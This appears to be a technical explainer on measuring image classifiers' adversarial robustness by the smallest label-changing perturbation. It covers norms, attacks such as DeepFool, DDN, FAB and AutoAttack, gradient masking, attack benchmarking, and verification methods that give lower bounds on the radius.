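# Measuring an image classifier's robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes its answer, and summarising it over a validation set

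## What the radius of an image is

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Researchers usually grade it by its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Accuracy does not measure how close each correct answer is to being wrong. For many classifiers, a change too faint for a person to notice will turn a correct answer into an error. The radius of an image is the size of the smallest change that causes such an error. A validation set (labelled images not used in training) yields thousands of radii, which researchers summarise, for example, as an average, a minimum or a curve.

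### Images as points in a space

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 3,072 in all. We can treat this list as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses "pixel" for a position in the picture and "dimension" for a single number, and scales every number to lie between 0 and 1.

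A neural network computes one score per class from these numbers and outputs the class with the highest score. It therefore divides the space into class regions, as *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) describes. The decision boundary is the surface where two labels tie for the highest score. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary, and some points lie arbitrarily close to it.

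Surprisingly, ordinary photographs also lie close to it. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to observe this, in 2013. They produced pairs of images that people could not tell apart but that networks labelled differently. The altered image in each pair is called an adversarial example, and the difference between the two images is called the perturbation. Wu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on German road signs, where a perturbation of length 0.88 changes the answer from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". Whether 0.88 is large depends on how length is measured.

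### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation r is itself a list of numbers, one per dimension, and a norm is a rule that turns the list into a single size. Take a grey picture of four pixels with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.40, and change it to 0.20, 0.53, 0.76 and 0.40. Then r = (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0), and the four usual norms give four sizes:

- ℓ0 counts the numbers that changed: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the changes without their signs: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
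- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.04.

(Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling r does not double the count. It also needs a convention for colour, because repainting one pixel can change three numbers.)

Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. If one perturbation changes all 3,072 numbers of a colour image by 0.031 and another changes a single number from 0 to 1, the first is far smaller in ℓ∞ (0.031 against 1) but larger in ℓ2 (about 1.7 against 1). A radius therefore means little without its norm. This comparison doesn't show whether any of these norms matches what people see.

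Sizes in ℓ∞ are often written as fractions such as 8/255. Most digital images store each number as a whole level from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts the levels on a scale from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of size 8/255 changes no number by more than eight levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) treats 1/255 as a natural minimum, because storage has already discarded any finer detail and a classifier should not react to it. Some papers use other scales. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) gives a limit of 20 on the raw 0–255 scale, which is 20/255, or about 0.078. In one experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues give the size of a single level as 0.007 rather than 1/255 (about 0.004), because the network they attacked rescales its inputs differently.

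### The definition, and what counts as wrong

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and y for the true label. The radius of x is

the smallest ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) ≠ y and x + r is still a valid image.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with "valid" meaning that every number stays between 0 and 1. Giraudon and colleagues leave out the validity condition. Without it, the minimum is taken over a larger set of perturbations, so the radius can only stay the same or shrink.

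The choice of y on the right-hand side matters because papers differ in what they compare the new answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the literature by this choice in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, and the labels used here come from *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019). Under "prediction change", a perturbation succeeds if the answer differs from the classifier's own earlier answer. Under "corrupted instance", which is the definition above, the answer must differ from the true label of the original image. Under "error region", it must differ from the true label of the changed image.

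The error-region version best matches the ordinary meaning of "wrong", because if somebody redraws a 3 until it really is an 8, the answer "8" is not a mistake. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this version for theory, and show on a simple learning problem over strings of bits that the definitions can give significantly different results. But it needs true labels for every changed image, which are normally unavailable. All three versions agree when the classifier starts out correct and no perturbation of the relevant size changes what the image really shows. The second condition seems a fair assumption for small perturbations of photographs, but is more doubtful for large radii.

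The choice between the true label and the predicted label as the reference matters in practice for images that the classifier already gets wrong. If the reference is the true label, such an image has a radius of zero, because r = 0 already satisfies the condition. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from their own definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. If the reference is the predicted label, the image has a positive radius, equal to its distance from the boundary of the region where the classifier gives that wrong label.

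Measuring the radius from the predicted label can reward a classifier for wrong answers. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the radius this way and observe that only a constant classifier can keep it above a fixed positive value everywhere. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image would be perfectly robust by this definition, although its radius measured from the true label would be zero on every image that is not a cat. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, astuteness, which counts an image only if the answer is correct and the radius is large enough.

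Measuring the radius from the predicted label is appropriate at run time, when there is no true label. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports exact radii for correctly and wrongly classified handwritten digits, and proposes using the radius to judge how far to trust each answer, rejecting any input whose radius falls below a threshold. The true label is the better reference for grading a model on labelled images, and misclassified images are then given a radius of zero.

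### A radius worked out by hand

The radius has an exact formula for a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per dimension and b is a constant, and it picks the class by the sign of the score. For example, if a two-pixel image is x = (0.6, 0.3) and the classifier has w = (3, −4) and b = −0.1, the score is 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. The classifier therefore picks the positive class, which we assume is correct.

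A perturbation r changes the score by w·r. For a given ℓ2 length, the score falls fastest if r points directly against w, and it then falls by ‖w‖₂ = √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of length. Using up a score of 0.5 takes a length of 0.5/5 = 0.1. In general,

ℓ2 radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gets the same result from geometry, since the smallest perturbation moves x straight to the nearest point on the boundary. Here that perturbation is (−0.06, 0.08). The new image is (0.54, 0.38), and its score is 1.62 − 1.52 − 0.1 = 0, so it lies on the boundary.

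If we measure in ℓ∞ instead, each pixel may move by up to ε. Lowering the first pixel by ε and raising the second by ε reduces the score the most, by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. Setting 7ε = 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.071, or 18/255. The divisor is now 7, the ℓ1 norm of w, instead of 5. In ℓ1, the best perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the divisor is 4, the ℓ∞ norm of w, and the radius is 0.125.

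The divisor in each case is the dual norm, which is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can shift the score. For ℓp it is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which pairs ℓ2 with itself and ℓ1 with ℓ∞. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) attributes the general formula to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. One can also picture the radius by growing a ball (a cube in ℓ∞) around x until it touches the boundary, as in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018).

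The ℓ1 norm in the divisor makes the radius small for real images, because it adds up over thousands of dimensions. If a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, the ℓ1 norm of w is about 154. An image with a score of 1 then has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0065, less than two levels out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.25.

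With more than two classes, each other class contributes a flat piece of boundary, and the radius is the distance to the nearest piece. That piece need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the correct class leads class B by 0.5 and class C by 0.3, and the corresponding weight differences have ℓ2 norms of 5 and 2. Class C is closer in score, but its boundary is 0.15 away, while class B's is only 0.10 away. To save time, Bastani and colleagues search only toward the class with the second-highest score, which can overestimate the radius.

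Deep networks have curved or many-faceted decision boundaries, and no formula gives the distance from an image to them. One has to search for the nearest image that the network classifies differently, or prove that there is none within some distance.

### One quantity, many names

The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer equals the radius of the largest ball around the image within which the answer stays the same. Researchers thinking about attackers therefore tend to call this radius a minimum, while those thinking about guarantees often call it a maximum. Wu and colleagues define their "maximum safe radius" as the minimum distance to an adversarial example. In work on verifying networks by proof, *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) uses "critical ε", and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned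 Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses "local robustness radius".

| Name | Used by | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| minimal adversarial perturbation | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | predicted |
| pointwise robustness | Bastani and colleagues | predicted |
| robustness radius | Wang and colleagues | predicted |
| maximum safe radius | Wu and colleagues | predicted |
| local robustness radius | Elsaleh and colleagues | predicted |
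| radius of robustness | Giraudon and colleagues | true |
| critical ε | Bosman and colleagues | true |

Apart from the reference label, the definitions differ in how they treat the boundary. In the linear example, a perturbation of exactly 0.1 produces a tie and a slightly longer one flips the answer. Successful perturbations can therefore get as close to 0.1 as we like, but none is the smallest, so several of these definitions use an infimum (a greatest lower bound) instead of a minimum. Bosman and colleagues note that in theory the critical ε and the smallest harmful perturbation differ by an indistinguishably small amount. In practice they test a grid of sizes, so the gap is at least one grid step, and it widens when a computation runs out of time or memory. Wu and colleagues also cap the radius by recording a value just above the distance they search if no adversarial example exists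 within it.

"Maximum radius" is the term most likely to mislead, because it is used in three ways. Suppose a validation set has five images with radii 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0, and the first image is misclassified.

In *QVIP* (2022), a method for verifying networks that compute with low-precision numbers, each input has its own "maximum robustness radius", so the term means the same as "radius" for each of our five images. Giraudon and colleagues also describe work on the "maximum safety radius of a classifier on a dataset", the largest distance that is safe for every correctly classified image. Here it is 0.3, the smallest radius among the four correctly classified images. The phrase could also mean the largest radius in the set, here 2.0. Scionis and colleagues write this value as ε_min and need it as the end point of their curves, because it is the perturbation size at which no image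 is still classified correctly. The terms "smallest radius" and "largest radius" avoid the confusion.

Every measure in this family first estimates a radius for each image in the validation set, then summarises the radii. The five radii above have a mean of 0.74 and a median of 0.5. An error in estimating a radius can affect the mean and median differently. If a search misses the last image's nearest failure and returns 2.6 instead of the true 2.0, the mean rises to 0.86 but the median stays at 0.5.

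## Finding the radius from above with attacks

For deep networks, researchers usually estimate the radius with an attack, an algorithm that searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.8, the radius is at most 0.8, but it could be 0.1. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the radius, but failing to find a smaller perturbation doesn't give a lower bound, however long the attack runs.

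A search can err only by returning perturbations that are too large, so a poor one makes the model look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that the upper bound may be useless if the attack is weak and often fails.

A summary over the validation set has to account for images where the attack finds no perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) leaves these failures out of the mean, but in the median it counts each one as the distance from the image to a plain grey image. Because the mean excludes failures, an attack that fails on the hardest images can have a smaller mean than one that succeeds on them.

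### DeepFool step by step

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015, repeatedly applies the formula for a linear classifier to a network that is not linear. It needs the network's gradients. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes with each number in the image, and it takes the place of the weights w in the linear formula. With two classes, the algorithm runs as follows:

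1. Compute the score f and its gradient ∇f at the current image, which at first is the original.
2. Treat the network as if it were linear with these values, and move straight to the boundary of that linear approximation. The step is −f·∇f / ‖∇f‖₂².
3. If the network's answer has changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1 from the new image.
4. Add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02, because the search often ends on the boundary and not beyond it.

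For example, a classifier might score two-pixel images with the curved function f = x₁x₂ − 0.1, where a positive score means the answer is correct. At the image x = (0.8, 0.5), the score is 0.3 and the gradient is (x₂, x₁) = (0.5, 0.8). The first step is −(0.3/0.89)·(0.5, 0.8), which leads to about (0.63, 0.23), where the score is still 0.045. The second step leads to (0.608, 0.167), and the third to (0.608, 0.165), where the score is almost zero. The total perturbation has length 0.387, or 0.394 after the 2% overshoot. But the nearest boundary point to x is (0.732, 0.137), which is 0.370 away.

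DeepFool overestimates the radius here because every step after the first moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, which has already moved away from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their greedy method may not find the smallest perturbation.

With more than two classes, let c be the network's original answer. At the current image xᵢ, DeepFool computes two things for every other class k:

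gₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) and wₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ).

The distance to the linearised boundary of class k is |gₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l for which this distance is smallest and takes the step

rᵢ = (|gₗ| / ‖wₗ‖₂²) · wₗ.

It then linearises again, so the chosen class can change between steps. For other norms, the dual norm of wₖ replaces ‖wₖ‖₂ in the distance, as it does for a linear classifier, and the step also changes to suit the norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

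### How much the attack mattered in 2015

The main fast alternative to DeepFool at the time was the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step, changing every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two methods on a Network in Network (NIN) classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. They divided each perturbation's ℓ2 length by the image's ℓ2 length and averaged the results. The average was 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.12 for the fast gradient sign method, about five times as large.

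Part of this gap comes from how they ran the weaker method. They used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so an image that needed only a tiny change was still counted as needing the full ε. The method also suits ℓ∞ better than ℓ2, since it changes every number in the image by the same amount. Measured in ℓ∞, the gap on NIN shrinks to a factor of three (0.008 against 0.024). The method Szegedy and colleagues used when they first found adversarial examples came to 0.024 in ℓ2, very close to DeepFool, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool.

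The choice of attack could also reverse the ranking of two networks. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, DeepFool gave robustness estimates of 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, so CaffeNet looked more robust. The fast gradient sign method gave 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet looked more robust.

### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

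DeepFool is an early minimum-norm attack. Such an attack aims at the radius directly: it tries to make ‖r‖ as small as possible, subject to the classifier being wrong on x + r. A fixed-budget attack swaps the goal and the constraint:

make the classifier's error on x + r as large as possible, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

In both cases x + r must remain a valid image. The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small steps that increase the classifier's error, and whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget ε, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Rony and colleagues explain that the fixed-budget problem is easier because moving a point back inside a ball is simple geometry, while there is no equally simple way to move a point to where the classifier is wrong.

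A fixed-budget attack only tests whether it can change the classifier's answer for each image within that budget. A success at ε = 8/255 shows that the radius is at most 8/255, but a failure shows nothing for certain. Testing another budget requires another run. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, and those distances give an estimate of robust accuracy (the share of images that stay correctly classified) at every budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, timed both kinds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD, a fixed-budget attack, took 31,900 seconds with 100 random restarts to cover five budgets in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Their minimum-norm attack, FAB, took 12,093 seconds with the same number of restarts. PGD could save time by skipping images already misclassified at a smaller budget.

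AutoAttack, the standard test used by the public leaderboard RobustBench, also works at one fixed budget. It runs four attacks in turn: two versions of APGD (PGD with an automatically adjusted step size), FAB, and Square, which needs no gradients.

### How later minimum-norm attacks search

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack turns the constraint into a penalty. In the version that accepts any wrong answer, it minimises

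‖r‖₂² + c · max(lead of the correct class, 0),

where the lead is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The constant c sets the price of still being classified correctly. If c is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image almost unchanged, and the attack fails. If it is too large, the search rushes across the boundary and pays little attention to distance. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. They therefore search for the smallest workable c separately for each image. This is expensive, because the right value varies enormously: Rony and colleagues found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST.

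Rony and colleagues' DDN (decoupled direction and norm) attack does not use c. It keeps the perturbed image on a sphere around the original. If the current perturbation fools the network, the sphere's radius shrinks by 5%, and if not, it grows by 5%. Gradient steps also turn the perturbation towards directions more likely to fool the network. The perturbed image therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary, and the attack returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN with 300 steps took half an hour and found perturbations with a mean ℓ2 size of 0.375, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and found a mean of 0.469.

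Rony and colleagues also showed that DeepFool can be badly misleading on networks hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images). They compared two such MNIST networks, one from Madry and colleagues and one of their own, trained with DDN. DeepFool gave mean ℓ2 sizes of 4.96 for the Madry network and 3.94 for theirs. When they kept the smallest perturbation that DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or DDN had found for each image, the means fell to 1.69 and 2.45. DeepFool had overstated the Madry network's mean almost threefold and put the two networks in the opposite order. The Carlini-Wagner attack alone gives the same new order (2.08 and 2.52), so the reversal doesn't depend on DDN, which might favour a network trained with it.

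FAB (fast adaptive boundary) linearises the boundary at each step, as DeepFool does, but projects both the current point and the original image onto it. It then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, to stay closer to the original image. In the two-pixel example, DeepFool ended at (0.608, 0.165), a distance of 0.387 from the original. Linearising there and projecting the original image onto the resulting line gives (0.702, 0.139), which the classifier already gets wrong. This point is 0.374 from the original, much closer to the true minimum of 0.370. DeepFool stops at its first success, whereas FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original after each success and continues searching.

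Three other attacks are common in current work. FMN (fast minimum-norm) grows and shrinks its perturbation much as DDN does, but works in all four norms. ALMA uses a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner do, but adjusts the penalty's weight during a single run. σ-zero is for ℓ0, the number of changed inputs. This number has no useful gradient because it changes in whole steps, so σ-zero minimises a smooth approximation of it.

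### Gradient masking

Most of these attacks follow gradients, so they fail when a network's gradients are useless, even if a small perturbation would change its answer. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The scale of the scores alone can cause this. A network turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the correct class leads by 10, the runner-up gets a probability of about 0.00005. If we multiply all scores by 100, the lead becomes 1,000 and the computer rounds the runner-up's probability to zero. The highest score still belongs to the same class at every point, so no radius has changed. But cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, is computed from these probabilities, so its gradient is now zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

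The best-known case is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the class probabilities of a first. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes it as an example of gradient masking. The defence appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner traced this to the large numbers that the distilled network feeds into softmax. They scaled those numbers down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The new attacks in their longer paper, which use the scores directly instead of the probabilities, succeeded on all images.

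Croce and Hein give a later example, a CIFAR-10 network from a 2020 defence paper. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 90.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. After they divided its scores by a million, which changes none of its answers, PGD lowered this to 12.9%, or 2.5% with larger steps. FAB reached 0.3% on the original network. This kind of masking doesn't affect FAB because it divides a difference of scores by the size of that difference's gradient, so any common factor cancels.

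FAB is immune only to changes in the scale of the scores. Some defences include a step that has no gradient, or add randomness that makes gradients misleading. Rony and colleagues describe how other researchers broke several of these defences by running the real network forwards but using an approximate gradient on the backward pass. Such an attack has to be designed for the particular defence.

### Training against one attack

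A network can also do well against one attack because it was trained with that attack. Bastani and colleagues tested this in 2016 with LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits. They used two attacks to estimate the share of test images with an ℓ∞ radius of at most 20/255. The baseline was the method of Szegedy and colleagues. The second attack, developed by Bastani and colleagues, relies on common networks being made up of many linear pieces. It searches only the piece that contains the image, where linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the nearest failure efficiently.

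| Network | Share of images found by the baseline attack | Share found by Bastani's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| After two rounds of training against the baseline attack | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| After two rounds of training against Bastani's attack | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training against the baseline attack cut the number of vulnerable images by a quarter when measured with that attack, but barely changed it when measured with the better attack. The second network also ranks above the third under the baseline attack, but clearly below it under the better one. The third network was trained against the better attack, which may give it an advantage in the last column, but it also improved on the original network under the baseline attack, which it had not trained against. The fast gradient sign method, run at the same budget, found only one vulnerable image among the 10,000 in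 the test set.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something similar when they trained NIN further on fast-gradient-sign images. The gain in robustness looked larger when they measured it with the fast gradient sign method than with DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method also did not show a loss of robustness that occurred after the first round of training.

### AttackBench and the best known attack

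No single attack is reliable, so evaluators now run many and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The size of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the image's radius, so the smallest gives the tightest bound, and adding an attack can never loosen it.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used this minimum to grade the attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They limited each attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward pass (to get scores) and each backward pass (to get gradients) as one query. They turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching for the smallest perturbation budget at which each succeeded.

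The grade compares two curves of robust accuracy against budget, one from the attack under test and one from the per-image minimum over all attacks. Scionis and colleagues call the second curve the attack frontier and the grade the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (ρ(0)·ε_min − A) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − A\*).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unchanged images, and ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve and A\* is the area under the frontier, both from 0 to ε_min. An attack scores 1 if it matches the frontier and 0 if it finds no successful perturbation up to ε_min.

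For example, suppose the best known distances are the five radii used earlier: 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. Then ρ(0) is 0.8, ε_min is 2.0, and their product is 1.6. Each image adds a fifth of its distance to the area, so A\* is 0.74. If an attack returns 0, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.6, the last distance is capped at 2.0, and A is 0.82. The AOI is (1.6 − 0.82)/(1.6 − 0.74), or about 91%.

This example shows two weaknesses of the index. The attack's error on the last image doesn't lower its score, because the areas are computed only up to ε_min. The hardest image also sets the scale for all the others. If its best known distance had been 10 and the attack had found it, the same errors on the second and fourth images would have given an AOI of 98.6%. An attack can therefore score near 100% despite sizeable errors on images with small radii.

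On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, DDN averaged 92.9%, level with APGD. DeepFool scored 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another. σ-zero was the best attack in ℓ0, with 98.4%. No attack reached 100% in any norm. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its length does not set the step size, and none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step.

The software can matter as much as the algorithm. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, reports that APGD's ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 drops from 90.9% to 26% in a different library. The weaker version restarts from five random points instead of one, so it runs out of queries before trying the smaller budgets. Someone using that library could unknowingly report a robustness figure that is far too high.

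### Attack ensembles against AutoAttack

Running a hundred attacks on every new model takes too much computation. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues looked for small combinations of attacks that come close to the frontier with a fixed number of queries. They chose from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Most could restart from random points, and all could target particular wrong classes. Starting with no queries allocated, their procedure repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per added query. The resulting ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each extends the one before. Strong attacks get many restarts, while some others get only 100 or 200 queries, after which they rarely improve the result.

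They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The average AOI on the new models stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that on the first 17, so the ensembles do not seem to be tailored to the models that shaped them. At 12,000 queries, the comparison with AutoAttack came out as follows:

| Norm | Ensemble at least as good on the whole curve (AOI) | Ensemble at least as good at the reference budget | Mean robust accuracy under the ensemble, compared with AutoAttack |
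|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 models | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The reference budgets are the usual ones for AutoAttack, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ensembles did best in ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the reference budget. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble. In ℓ∞, for which most of the tested models had been hardened, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the reference budget.

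Neither comparison is quite even. The ensembles target the whole curve and AutoAttack a single budget, so each does better at its own task. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines, which makes its AOI approximate. The largest ensemble also uses more queries than AutoAttack, which never needed more than 7,006 per image on these 13 models. AutoAttack still looks like the better choice for somebody who wants only the robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, but the ensembles are the stronger tool for finding radii.

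### Why the best known attack may still be far off

An AOI of 99% means that an attack comes close to the best attack in the pool, but it doesn't measure how close the pool comes to the true radius. If every attack in the pool shares a weakness, the frontier overestimates the radius and the scores stay high. The error could be large. On Croce and Hein's masked network, a frontier built from ordinary PGD alone would have put robust accuracy at 90.2%, and PGD would have had an AOI of 100%.

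Scionis and colleagues use a much more varied pool, but it contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it cannot faithfully test defences that hide gradients or have none. Even on ordinary models, the ensembles miss some failures. On one ImageNet model, 32.2% of images were still classified correctly after AutoAttack at the ℓ∞ reference budget, compared with 33.1% after the largest ensemble, so the ensemble overestimated the distance for at least nine of the 1,000 images.

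This uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. To save queries, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if its curve from the 4,000-query ensemble already lies below an established model's curve from the 12,000-query one, since more queries could only lower the new model's curve further. This is correct as long as the established model's curve stays where it is. But that curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it more than the new model's, as happened to the Madry network when Rony and colleagues looked beyond DeepFool. Knowing how far an attack's distance can be from an image's radius requires a lower bound on that radius, which only a proof or a statistical guarantee can supply.

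## Bounding the radius from below with proofs and certificates

Suppose the best attack on an image changes the classifier's answer with a perturbation of size 0.8, and a proof shows that no perturbation of size 0.5 or less can do so. The radius then lies between 0.5 and 0.8. If a better proof rules out perturbations up to size 0.78, the attack was almost optimal for this image, which running more attacks could not have shown.

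Over a whole validation set at a fixed budget, the true robust accuracy likewise lies between the share of images that a proof covers and the share that no attack has broken. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on MNIST digits. A fast proof method covered 14% of the images and a slower one covered 22%. Running the slower method only on images where the fast one failed brought the total to 36%. The combination covered more than the slower method alone because the slower method often failed to converge. The paper puts the upper limit at 48%, so the status of 12% of the images remains unknown.

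### How a verifier checks one budget

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a budget ε, and tries to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere within ε of the image. A complete verifier, given enough time, returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return neither, even for an image with no counterexample within ε, but it never certifies an image that has one.

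Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two states, on and off. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is linear, and the lowest score within a budget is easy to compute.

For example, suppose a network reads a two-pixel image and has two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The correct class leads by 0.5 − h₁ − h₂. At the image (0.5, 0.5), both units output zero and the lead is 0.5. We want to know whether any perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can change the answer.

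A crude incomplete method bounds each unit separately. The two pixels can move apart by 0.4, so each unit can reach 0.4, and the lead is at least 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3. This bound is too low to prove that the answer stays the same, because it allows both units to reach 0.4 at once, which is impossible.

Branch and bound splits the problem by the state of the units. At a budget of 0.2, if x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is zero and the lead is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is zero and the same bound holds. The lead is positive in both branches, so the image is safe at 0.2. At a budget of 0.3, the first branch contains the image (0.8, 0.2), where the lead is −0.1 and the answer is wrong. The true radius is 0.25, but the crude method can't prove the image safe beyond 0.125.

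Mixed-integer programming (MIP) expresses the choice between states as constraints. Let z be a unit's input, which we know lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let h be its output. We add a switch a that can only be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. For each rival class, a general-purpose solver then looks for the smallest lead over all images within the budget and all settings of the switches. If all these minima are positive, the image is safe.

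A network with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ branches. Verifiers skip most of them by computing quick bounds and dropping any branch that the bounds show is safe, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Small perturbation budgets are usually easier to verify, since fewer units can change state.

### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

If an image is safe at one budget, it is safe at every smaller one. Binary search can therefore locate the radius, halving the remaining range with each query. In the example above, the answers at 0.2 and 0.3 place the radius between them. Some verifiers minimise the perturbation directly, but Bosman and colleagues chose repeated queries because they work with any verifier.

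For MNIST they used a grid of 200 ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.399. Binary search needs at most eight queries on such a grid if every query returns an answer. In practice some queries take seconds, while others reach the one-hour limit or run out of memory. Bosman and colleagues therefore used k-binary search, which runs k queries at the same time and spaces them evenly over the remaining range. With k = 2, the first two queries might test 0.133 and 0.267. What happens next depends on which query finishes first:

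- If 0.267 turns out to be safe, 0.133 must be safe too, and the search cancels the query there.
- If there is a counterexample within 0.133, it also lies within 0.267, and the search cancels the query at 0.267.
- If 0.133 turns out to be safe, or there is a counterexample within 0.267, the other query is still useful. It keeps running, and a new query starts at the midpoint of the range that remains.

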